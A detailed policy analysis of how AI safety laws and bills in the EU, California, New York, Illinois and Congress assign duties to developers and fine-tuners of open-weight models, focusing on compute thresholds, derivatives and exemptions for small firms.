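The main objection is that a model's risk does not depend on how many people its releaser employs. Someone with $200 could remove Llama 2's refusals, and the resulting model works equally well whether a student or a multinational uploads it. Most small releasers have few users, but nobody can be sure which uploads will become popular.

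Headcount and revenue are poor measures of a firm's resources. Under the EU definition, a firm with fewer than 250 staff can count as small or medium-sized if either its turnover or its balance sheet is below a limit, so an independent start-up with no sales and a billion euros in the bank can qualify. Size limits can also discourage growth, which was one reason for extending relief to small mid-caps. American states have used revenue thresholds and academic exclusions, which raise some of the same difficulties.

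Defenders of exemptions can reply that someone who spends $200 to strip a model's safeguards and cause harm would not file a training summary anyway, so exempting small releasers from that duty would reduce safety very little. This argument is persuasive for documentation, but not for bans, which give the authorities grounds to act against the person who causes the harm. It also does not apply to a well-meaning modifier who damages a model's safeguards without noticing. A short test before release could catch that mistake and need not cost much.

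Slater would match duties to what each developer knows and controls, and does not argue for a blanket exemption for open developers. Knowledge and control seem a better test than size. A hobbyist cannot monitor the people who download a model but knows what data went into the fine-tuning and can describe it in a page. A larger company that publishes weights has no more control over the people who download them, though it can afford more testing before release.

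Lower fines are easier to justify than exemptions, because they leave the duty in place. Applying the usual rule for small firms to model providers would reduce the twelve-person firm's maximum fine from €15 million to €60,000. The rule would need a minimum, however, because a limit of 3 per cent of turnover, read literally, means that a start-up with no turnover could not be fined.

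## California's vetoed bill of 2024: keeping the duty with the original developer

European law leaves it unclear who, if anyone, owes duties for a new version of an open-weight model that someone has cheaply fine-tuned. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have settled the question. Under Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, the company that trained the original model would have stayed responsible unless a modifier added millions of dollars' worth of training, in which case the modifier would have taken over. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both from Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

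### Who was responsible for which version

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to a "covered model", meaning one trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of rented computing at average market prices. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $114 million, so the two thresholds were close.

Few if any models met the bill's thresholds at the time. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the threshold compute. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released the next month, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Cursor's Composer 2, at an estimated 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, would also have been well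 outside the bill.

For models above the threshold, the bill sorted outsiders' versions as follows.

| What an outsider did to a covered model | Status of the result | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it unchanged | Derivative | Original developer |
| Altered it without fine-tuning | Derivative | Original developer |
| Combined it with other software | Derivative | Original developer |
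| Fine-tuned it below the threshold | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million | New covered model | Whoever fine-tuned it |

The bill did not mention merging or quantising, but it defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to additional data. Neither procedure does that, so a merged or quantised copy would have counted as a derivative, however much it differed from the original. Someone who averaged two companies' covered models would have had no duties under the bill, and both companies would have been responsible for the result. The bill limited that responsibility by excluding harm from a combination of models if a company's own model had not materially contributed to it. The European guidelines do not settle how to treat such a merge.

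A student model distilled from a covered model and trained from scratch is not a copy, so it would not have been a derivative.

The clause on cheap fine-tuning appears to contain a drafting mistake. In August, legislators added the $10 million figure to the definition of a derivative as well as the definition of a new covered model. Read literally, the bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $200 was therefore neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

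Nobody seems to have intended this gap. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, likewise reads it as leaving responsibility for fine-tunes that cost less than $10 million with the original developer. A court would probably have agreed, since the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. The original developer would also have found it hard to use the gap, because its duties for the base model already included testing what people could turn that model into.

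### How the threshold moved

The California Legislature's 8 April version of the bill set no threshold for modifications and counted every modified copy of a model as a derivative. The only exception was a model trained entirely independently. Most of the duties applied to the developer of the "nonderivative" model. If a rival had downloaded that model and retrained it with ten times the original compute, the original developer would have remained responsible for the rival's product, and the rival would have had few duties.

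Wiener wrote in May that he was considering changes to the definition, and the California Legislature's version of 5 June changed it so that a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz welcomed this as a fix for the bill's biggest problem, arguing that a developer who did most of the work should bear the consequences. But that principle doesn't explain the 25 per cent threshold, because a modifier who reaches it has done only a fifth of the total training, and the original developer would hand over responsibility despite having done the other four fifths.

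The June version of the bill required developers who let others fine-tune their models to give those modifiers enough information to work out whether they had crossed the bill's threshold. The European Commission instead relies on a fallback threshold for modifiers who don't know how much compute was used to train the original model.

The percentage lasted about two weeks. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly committee proposed replacing it with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next amended version to 20 June. The committee did not explain why it preferred a fixed number. One likely reason is that modifiers can count their own operations without asking anyone else. The final text no longer required developers to supply the information.

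The new number worried the committee because the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety against anything an outsider could do with nearly a third of the original compute. The committee doubted that this was possible. It noted that, according to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI told customers that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples. Those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data.

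The committee's remedy was to let a state agency revise both compute thresholds from 2027, as evidence accumulated about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. This gave people who fine-tune open models a new worry, because the agency could in principle have lowered the thresholds enough to cover them.

The August amendments addressed that worry with the $10 million floor. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains the reasoning in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and no agency could change that. At the assumed price, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $34 million, so the floor would have made no difference at first. It would have mattered if the agency had set the compute threshold below about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount $10 million would buy.

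A second change in August concerned open models that several people had already fine-tuned. Someone who fine-tunes such a model further cannot always tell how much was done before. Calvin writes that the amendment made modifiers responsible only if they did the entire threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. That is fair to each modifier, but it ignores their combined training. If four unrelated companies had each spent $9 million fine-tuning the same model, one after another, none of them would have become its developer, and the original developer would presumably have remained responsible for the result of $36 million of other companies' training.

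Coordinated splitting would have been harder to get away with. Calvin expected courts to recognize the tactic, and they could have relied on the bill's definition of a "person", which included a group of people acting in concert.

### Fixed and relative lines compared

California's bill changed its fine-tuning threshold from a share of the original model's compute to a fixed amount. A year later the European Commission did the reverse, replacing the fixed thresholds in its draft with one-third of the original compute. The choice matters little for a model that only just qualified as covered, but a great deal for larger ones.

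| Compute used to train the original | 25 per cent of it (5 June version) | Fixed line (final version) | Fixed line as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 30 per cent |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 per cent |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 per cent |

With a relative line, a company could have spent about $140 million retraining the model in the middle row without becoming responsible for it, whereas the fixed line would have made it responsible at about $34 million. The fixed line therefore applies to large spenders more reliably as models grow, and a company with $34 million to spend on training can afford to test the result.

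The drawback is that it also ends the original developer's responsibility sooner. Someone who adds 3 per cent to the compute behind a very large model has probably changed it less than someone who adds 30 per cent to a smaller one. Most of what the new version can do still comes from the original developer's work, yet that developer is no longer responsible for it as a derivative. This is a strange result if danger depends mainly on the base model, as the fine-tuning experiments suggest. The bill reduced the problem slightly by requiring the original developer to address, in its safety plan, the possible use of its model to create another covered model.

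The California line was not completely fixed either, because it depended partly on dollar amounts. Mowshowitz expected computing to become cheap enough by 2027 for the dollar figures to matter more than the operation counts. If the price of compute had fallen to a tenth of the price assumed here, $10 million would have bought 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a modifier could have used almost three times as much compute as before without taking on duties. The smallest covered model would have needed ten times as much, so the effective share would have been 10 per cent.

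A dollar threshold has odd effects on original developers too. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which opposed the bill, pointed out that a company that trained a model just above the cost threshold would stay regulated permanently, while a competitor that trained an equal model six months later, when prices were lower, might escape regulation. The letter also noted that the cost of a training run is not always clear.

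### What the original developer owed

The main duty was to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused a "critical harm". The term covered only disasters, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

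Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and follow it. The protocol had to include tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and explain how those tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill expressly defined to include removing safeguards. The developer would therefore have had to consider what the model could do once someone had removed its refusals, not only how the released version performed on standard benchmarks.

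AGORA's full text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) sets out more duties that applied before release. Under the bill, the developer had to assess the model's ability to cause critical harm and keep its test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to build in suitable safeguards and to make it possible to trace a derivative's actions back to that derivative. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause a critical harm.

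After release, the developer would have had to review its safeguards every year, hire an outside auditor annually from 2026, and send the state attorney general a signed statement assessing the harms that the model and its derivatives might cause. One statement for the base model would have covered its derivatives, so developers would not have had to track thousands of uploads.

The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. The attorney general could seek these penalties only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk.

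The bill would have voided any licence term that passed this liability on to the people who downloaded a model. That would have given the original developer a stronger reason to test properly, but it would also have removed one of the developer's few ways to influence those people.

The bill placed no duties on modifiers below the threshold. Hobbyists and universities needed no exemption, since hardly any of them could spend $10 million on one fine-tuning run. General law still applied to them, including negligence and criminal law.

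### Copies nobody can switch off

The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which alarmed open-source developers more than any other provision did. The April version defined shutdown as stopping the model and all its derivatives on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. Some readers took this to mean that every published model would need a kill switch.

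Wiener (2024) replied in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the shutdown requirement ended once a developer had released the weights. The June amendments made this explicit, and the final text limited shutdown to training runs and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran the model, without altering the model. The bill also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to shut down customers' covered training runs.

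The developer's duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours was similarly limited to its own model and any derivatives it controlled, so it did not cover versions controlled by others.

The bill kept testing duties with the original developer but ended the shutdown and incident-reporting duties for released copies, so safety depended almost entirely on the decision to release. These limits were unavoidable, but they did not make open models any safer. Mowshowitz calls them a special exception for open models and warns that nobody could shut such a model down if that ever became necessary.

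### The dispute over strangers' changes

Opponents argued that no developer can be responsible for what others do to published weights. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Assembly committee, said liability should rest with the user who intended harm, and not default to a developer "who could not foresee, let alone block" every possible use. In its letter, the coalition called the bill's mixture of precaution and liability incompatible with open-source software.

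In a letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats in August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that companies would respond to the bill by no longer releasing open models. Smaller firms depend on those models because they cannot afford to train their own. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents feared that Meta would stop publishing its weights.

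The bill's defenders replied first that developers already had a similar duty. California law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, and Wiener pointed out that people could already sue a developer whose model caused harm. On this view, the bill mainly spelled out what reasonable care required. But Wiener conceded that this area of law was new and unsettled, so a developer could reasonably expect the bill to make a successful lawsuit more likely.

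The August amendments strengthened the defenders' case. Earlier versions required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, while the final one required reasonable care. A developer can take reasonable care and still fail to prevent harm. For the developer to be liable, the model also had to have "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin explains that a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and had gained nothing from the published one.

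The claim that nobody can take responsibility for what strangers do to a model is more convincing for some modifications than for others. It is weak when the strangers only remove refusals, because a developer can try that before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss without any law requiring it. If the test shows that the model has dangerous knowledge, the developer may be able to filter the training data instead of keeping the weights private.

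If a stripped model gave serious help with a biological weapon and no safeguard could survive fine-tuning, reasonable care might require the developer to withhold the weights. Lofgren's prediction would then come true for that model. Mowshowitz accepts this but argues that nobody should release such a model. The main disagreement is about how often this would happen, and whether developers, unsure what a jury would later call reasonable, would also withhold harmless models. The bill listed factors for courts to consider, such as the quality of the safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers, but none guaranteed that a careful developer would win.

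The opponents have a better argument about expensive modifications below the threshold. Suppose a well-funded laboratory spends $30 million further training a covered model on private experimental data. The original developer cannot obtain the data and has no practical way to simulate the result, so a court would probably find that it had taken reasonable care. The laboratory knows what it did, but the bill would not have required it to test or document anything. In practice, nobody would have been responsible for the modified model, even though responsibility formally stayed with the original developer.

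Another problem is that developers would have had to judge the risk of derivatives at release, although the methods and data for altering models keep improving. The annual review might have revealed that a published model had become more dangerous than expected, but the developer could not have changed copies already downloaded.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, raised a different objection, which the committee also records. The group said the bill would encourage firms to build on the largest companies' models instead of training their own, because modifiers had no duties. That may be true of firms near the threshold, but few start-ups were considering spending $100 million on training.

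### The veto and what outlasted it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He did not mention open weights, fine-tuning or derivatives.

This criticism has some merit. The Llama 2 model whose refusals researchers removed for under $200 was trained with less than 1 per cent of the compute in the bill's threshold. If a model of that size ever became able to help cause mass casualties, neither its developer nor its modifiers would have had any duties under SB 1047. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, which Wiener had added to reassure small companies. But the criticism supports a broader bill, which would have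 covered many more of the developers who were already objecting.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. He said it applied strict standards to even basic functions performed by a large system, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk or involved sensitive data. For open weights, this reasoning favours regulating whoever deploys the model, because the original developer does not know where copies will end up. Regulating deployers does little about a person who privately deploys a model to cause harm.

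Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should adopt safety protocols, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a document similar to SB 1047's written safety protocol, and a transparency report for each model they release. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law sets no particular safety standard and requires developers only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. Its fuller duties have a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, whereas SB 1047's threshold was based on training cost. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's "covered model derivative" and imposes no duty of reasonable care for what others make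 from published weights.

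## American state laws in force and the bills before Congress

SB 53 has a single clause about how to count compute where SB 1047 had detailed rules on derivatives. New York has copied the clause, Illinois has passed a very similar law, and one of the bills before Congress contains a version of the clause. It is still unclear whether the clause makes a small firm a "frontier developer" if it fine-tunes someone else's very large model.

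### The thresholds in the three state laws

California's law has applied since January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general purposes and suited to a wide range of uses. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

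Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model it releases. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must include summaries of their risk assessments in each transparency report and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

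The revenue threshold was added late. In July 2025, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed a threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million and required only the shorter report from developers below it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of a frontier developer as California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical, except that New York requires a link to the state and excludes some academic research. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It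 can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 6 July 2026. Most of its obligations apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar in scope and substance, so Illinois's compute threshold is presumably also 10^26 operations.

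Illinois differs mainly in requiring third-party audits. The audits and risk frameworks begin in January 2028, a year after disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and the maximum penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

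The California and New York laws count all the compute used to train a model, including its base model, and set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which few open-weight models are likely to have reached. The European criterion compares the compute a modifier added with the compute used to train the original model. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 so heavily to make Composer 2 that it probably became a provider under European law, but it probably has no obligations for Composer 2 in California or New York, because the model's total compute is well below their threshold.

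### A small firm that fine-tunes a very large model

Suppose a firm of 20 people downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP and publishes the result. The fine-tuning uses 1/20,000 of the original compute and costs about $11,000 at the price assumed earlier. The firm would be far below Europe's one-third threshold, and SB 1047 would have left responsibility for the firm's version with the original developer.

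Under SB 53, the compute that counts towards the threshold includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York text is the same.

On a broad reading, the firm is a frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, and the firm's version counts as a frontier model because its training used 2 × 10^26 operations in the original run plus 10^22 in fine-tuning, or 2.0001 × 10^26 in total. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the compute specification for frontier models, which counts the original run without requiring the same company to have carried it out.

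On a narrow reading, this firm is not a frontier developer. The definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and the firm has used a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The clause about later modifications then serves only to stop a developer from leaving its own later training out of the total.

Even without the narrow reading, the words about what the person has used would be needed to cover a developer that has started a large training run but not finished it. This weakens one possible argument for the narrow reading, that the words would otherwise be redundant because every frontier model has passed the threshold by definition.

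The legislature's stated purposes favour the narrow reading, but not decisively. In its findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it accepted that smaller companies' models might later need further legislation. However, a firm that republishes a slightly altered frontier model is not really behind the frontier, because its model can do nearly everything the original can. The legislature also told courts to interpret the law liberally in line with its purposes.

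A better argument for the narrow reading is that the broad one could cover large companies that have little to do with AI, because the $500 million threshold counts revenue of every kind. If a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales fine-tuned the same model to answer suppliers' questions, the broad reading would make it a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Office of Emergency Services, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, since they described their targets as the developers of the most advanced models.

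But under the narrow reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another spends about $23 million adding 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so neither is its frontier developer. Legislators could close this gap by counting the base model's compute but setting a minimum for what the modifier adds. A minimum of $10 million, the figure in SB 1047, would impose duties on the second company but not on the 20-person firm.

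No official guidance appears to choose between the readings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closest in its September 2025 analysis, which favours the narrow reading by describing the bill as aimed at developers who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". But its summary of the definitions repeats the wording about what a person has used and omits the clause about later modifications, so it does not address the conflict between them.

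Outside commentary doesn't help much either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* correctly describes the compute count as cumulative across initial training and later fine-tuning, but it does not address what happens when one company does the initial training and another does the fine-tuning.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must take advice from the open-source community, among others, and consider whether people can tell before they start training that the law will cover them, which fine-tuners currently cannot. The department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition, but that power was dropped. New York may clarify how its law applies to fine-tuners sooner, because the new office in its Department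 of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act.

### How little the firm would owe

Counting as a frontier developer would not burden the 20-person firm much. Its transparency report would have to give the firm's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. All of this can go in an ordinary model card. The firm might not have to publish a report at all, because SB 53 requires one only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version, and does not define how much modification is substantial.

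The firm would also have to report critical safety incidents it discovers, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against staff who raise concerns about such risk. In California and New York, the civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers. An employee in California could sue the firm for retaliation and recover legal fees, but the attorney general could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to publish a report.

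Even if the broad reading prevailed, the public would learn only who had published a derivative and what it was meant for. The required disclosures include no evidence of its safety, such as whether it still refuses dangerous requests. SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to summarise risk assessments, so a small modifier that accidentally damaged the safeguards in training could comply without finding out.

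Someone who only quantises a frontier model, or averages the weights of two, hasn't trained a model and so is probably not a frontier developer on either reading.

The original developer keeps a few duties relevant to derivatives. Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a large frontier developer that publishes weights should consider foreseeable modifications when it assesses risks. Its duty to secure the weights ends on release, because that duty covers only unreleased weights.

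Incident reporting is less clear. A developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", which may or may not include a stranger's fine-tuned copy. Reportable incidents include unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. But if the developer published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them, a modification with those results could still be authorised. The developer would then have to report it only if it fell under another heading, such as harm from a catastrophic risk.

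### What New York removed from its 2025 text

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered derivatives more fully than the current version does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to change it. The replacement, which closely follows California's law, became law on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

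The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model cost more than $5 million to train. At the price assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, so the equivalent compute threshold for a distilled model was less than a twentieth of that for other models.

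The $5 million minimum excluded small experiments. *RTFB the RAISE Act* gives the example of a hedge fund whose intern spends a couple of hundred dollars distilling a very large Llama model. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that spent $6 million on one distilled model would have been exempt. In practice the clause would mainly have covered the leading companies' own smaller models.

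The current text does not mention distillation. A student model trained from scratch is not a modification of its teacher, so only its own compute counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company can therefore train a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it private, distil it into a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publish the student's weights without a transparency report. Under the 2025 text, that student, costing about $5.7 million, would have been a frontier model. California's law has the same gap. A large developer would still have to assess the risks of using the teacher internally, but that assessment would not cover what outsiders might do with the student.

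The 2025 text excluded accredited colleges and universities, wherever they were, from the definition of a large developer to the extent that they were doing academic research. The current exclusion covers only institutions "in New York state" and Empire AI, a research consortium that the state supports, but it exempts their academic research from the whole Act.

Hardly any university can afford to run 10^26 operations itself, so the university exclusion matters mainly if the broad reading is right. Columbia could then fine-tune a published frontier model for research and have no obligations under the Act. A private university in Boston that did the same and let New Yorkers download the result would be a frontier developer, and a large one if its revenue exceeded $500 million, as it does at many large universities. Limiting the exclusion by geography makes little sense as safety policy, because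 the two universities' models would pose the same risk. California's law has no exclusion for universities.

Under the 2025 text, a developer that transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model also passed its duties to the recipient. The clause was written for sales and would not have affected people who download open weights, because a company that publishes a model under a licence keeps its rights.

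The current text has no such clause. It requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement to the state when ownership of a model changes, but a frontier developer is still whoever trained the model. If a company sells a frontier model outright, the seller arguably deploys it by handing it over and owes a transparency report then. A buyer that publishes the model unchanged did not train it and owes no report of its own, a gap that companies could exploit deliberately. The Act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without the required statement, but it doesn't define "large frontier model", and only large frontier developers have to file a statement.

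The rewrite also removed rules that would have made original developers consider derivatives more carefully. A large developer would have had to test whether others could modify its model, or use it to create another frontier model, in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. The rules would also have barred it from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer would have been responsible for harm another person caused with the model only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the person's actions were reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

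Those conditions fit the cheap removal of a model's refusals well, because developers can foresee it and test for it. In this respect the 2025 text resembled SB 1047. The current law requires large developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk but does not forbid them from releasing a model, however risky.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) takes its basic definitions from California but handles size differently.

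The bill's compute threshold is also 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. This definition omits California's wording about the computing power the person has used, which slightly weakens the narrow reading. A court could still decide that a firm that used 10^22 operations has not trained a model using 10^26, so the 20-person firm would be as unsure of its position under this bill as it is in California.

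If the firm did count, its derivative would not need an independent evaluation. Developers that pass only the compute threshold must provide transparency and incident reports, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A large frontier developer must also publish a risk framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows the framework. Only very large developers need an assessment by an independent organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

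A large developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large developer must have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test excludes a supermarket chain, which spends far less than $1 billion on AI development. The revenue test creates a different problem, because it excludes a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales, whatever it builds.

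The table shows what each law would require if the broad reading were correct and each organisation fine-tuned a published model above 10^26 FLOP. "Light" means a basic transparency report and incident reports, and "full" means those plus the duties of a large developer.

| Who fine-tunes the model | California | New York | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm of 20 people | Light | Light | Light |
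| Supermarket chain, $600 million revenue | Full | Full | Light |
| Private university in New York, $1 billion revenue, academic research | Full | None | Light |
| Private university in Boston, $1 billion revenue, academic research | Full | Full | Light |
| Laboratory with $2 billion to spend on AI and no revenue | Light | Light | Light |

Under the narrow reading, every cell would be "none" unless the organisation itself used more than 10^26 operations. The bill's spending test gives universities most of the protection that an exclusion would, although its definitions don't exclude them.

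For original developers, the most important part of the bill is its definition of a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill lists releasing the weights as an example, so a company that has sold access to a model for a year and then decides to publish the weights could not simply rely on its old assessment. This is sensible because published weights carry risks that paid access does not.

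The same definition is a poor fit for people who modify existing models. Someone who fine-tunes published weights changes the model itself but may not change how anyone deploys it. Yet the clause on counting compute also refers to a "substantial modification the developer applies" to an earlier model, as though the term meant further training. The Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial, and could specify whether removing a model's refusals qualifies. If the criteria covered only deployment, a cheap fine-tune with a large effect on safety would not require a new report.

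The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This would spare people who fine-tune open models the worry they had about SB 1047, which would have let an agency lower the compute threshold. But if a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

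Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). This would be a licensing system, which is much stricter than a release mandate. Early accounts of the bill leave open whether a derivative would need separate approval and whether small or academic releasers would be exempt.

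The effect on open-weight models depends heavily on whether every altered version of an advanced model counts as a new model. If it did, each version would have to wait for the government's permission. Even if only a small fraction of the derivatives uploaded each day came from advanced models, the regulator would spend much of its time on copies that someone had compressed or adapted to one job. Many hobbyists would stop publishing, and people who strip safeguards on purpose would upload anonymously.

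If derivatives needed no approval, the regulator's decision on the base model would in effect cover all of them, so the regulator would have to test that model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This seems the more workable system, but it needs an exception for heavy retraining. Otherwise, a company could spend tens of millions of dollars training an approved model further and release the result without review.

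A law with no provision on derivatives would leave courts to decide when a fine-tuned copy is a new model. This has proved hard in Europe, even with guidelines. Until courts decided, people who modify models would be unsure whether they needed a licence. A mistake could be more serious than failing to publish a transparency report, because the release itself would be illegal. An approval rule with no size threshold would also apply to a university or hobbyist whose version met the definition, whatever it cost to make.

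The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer reports that the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

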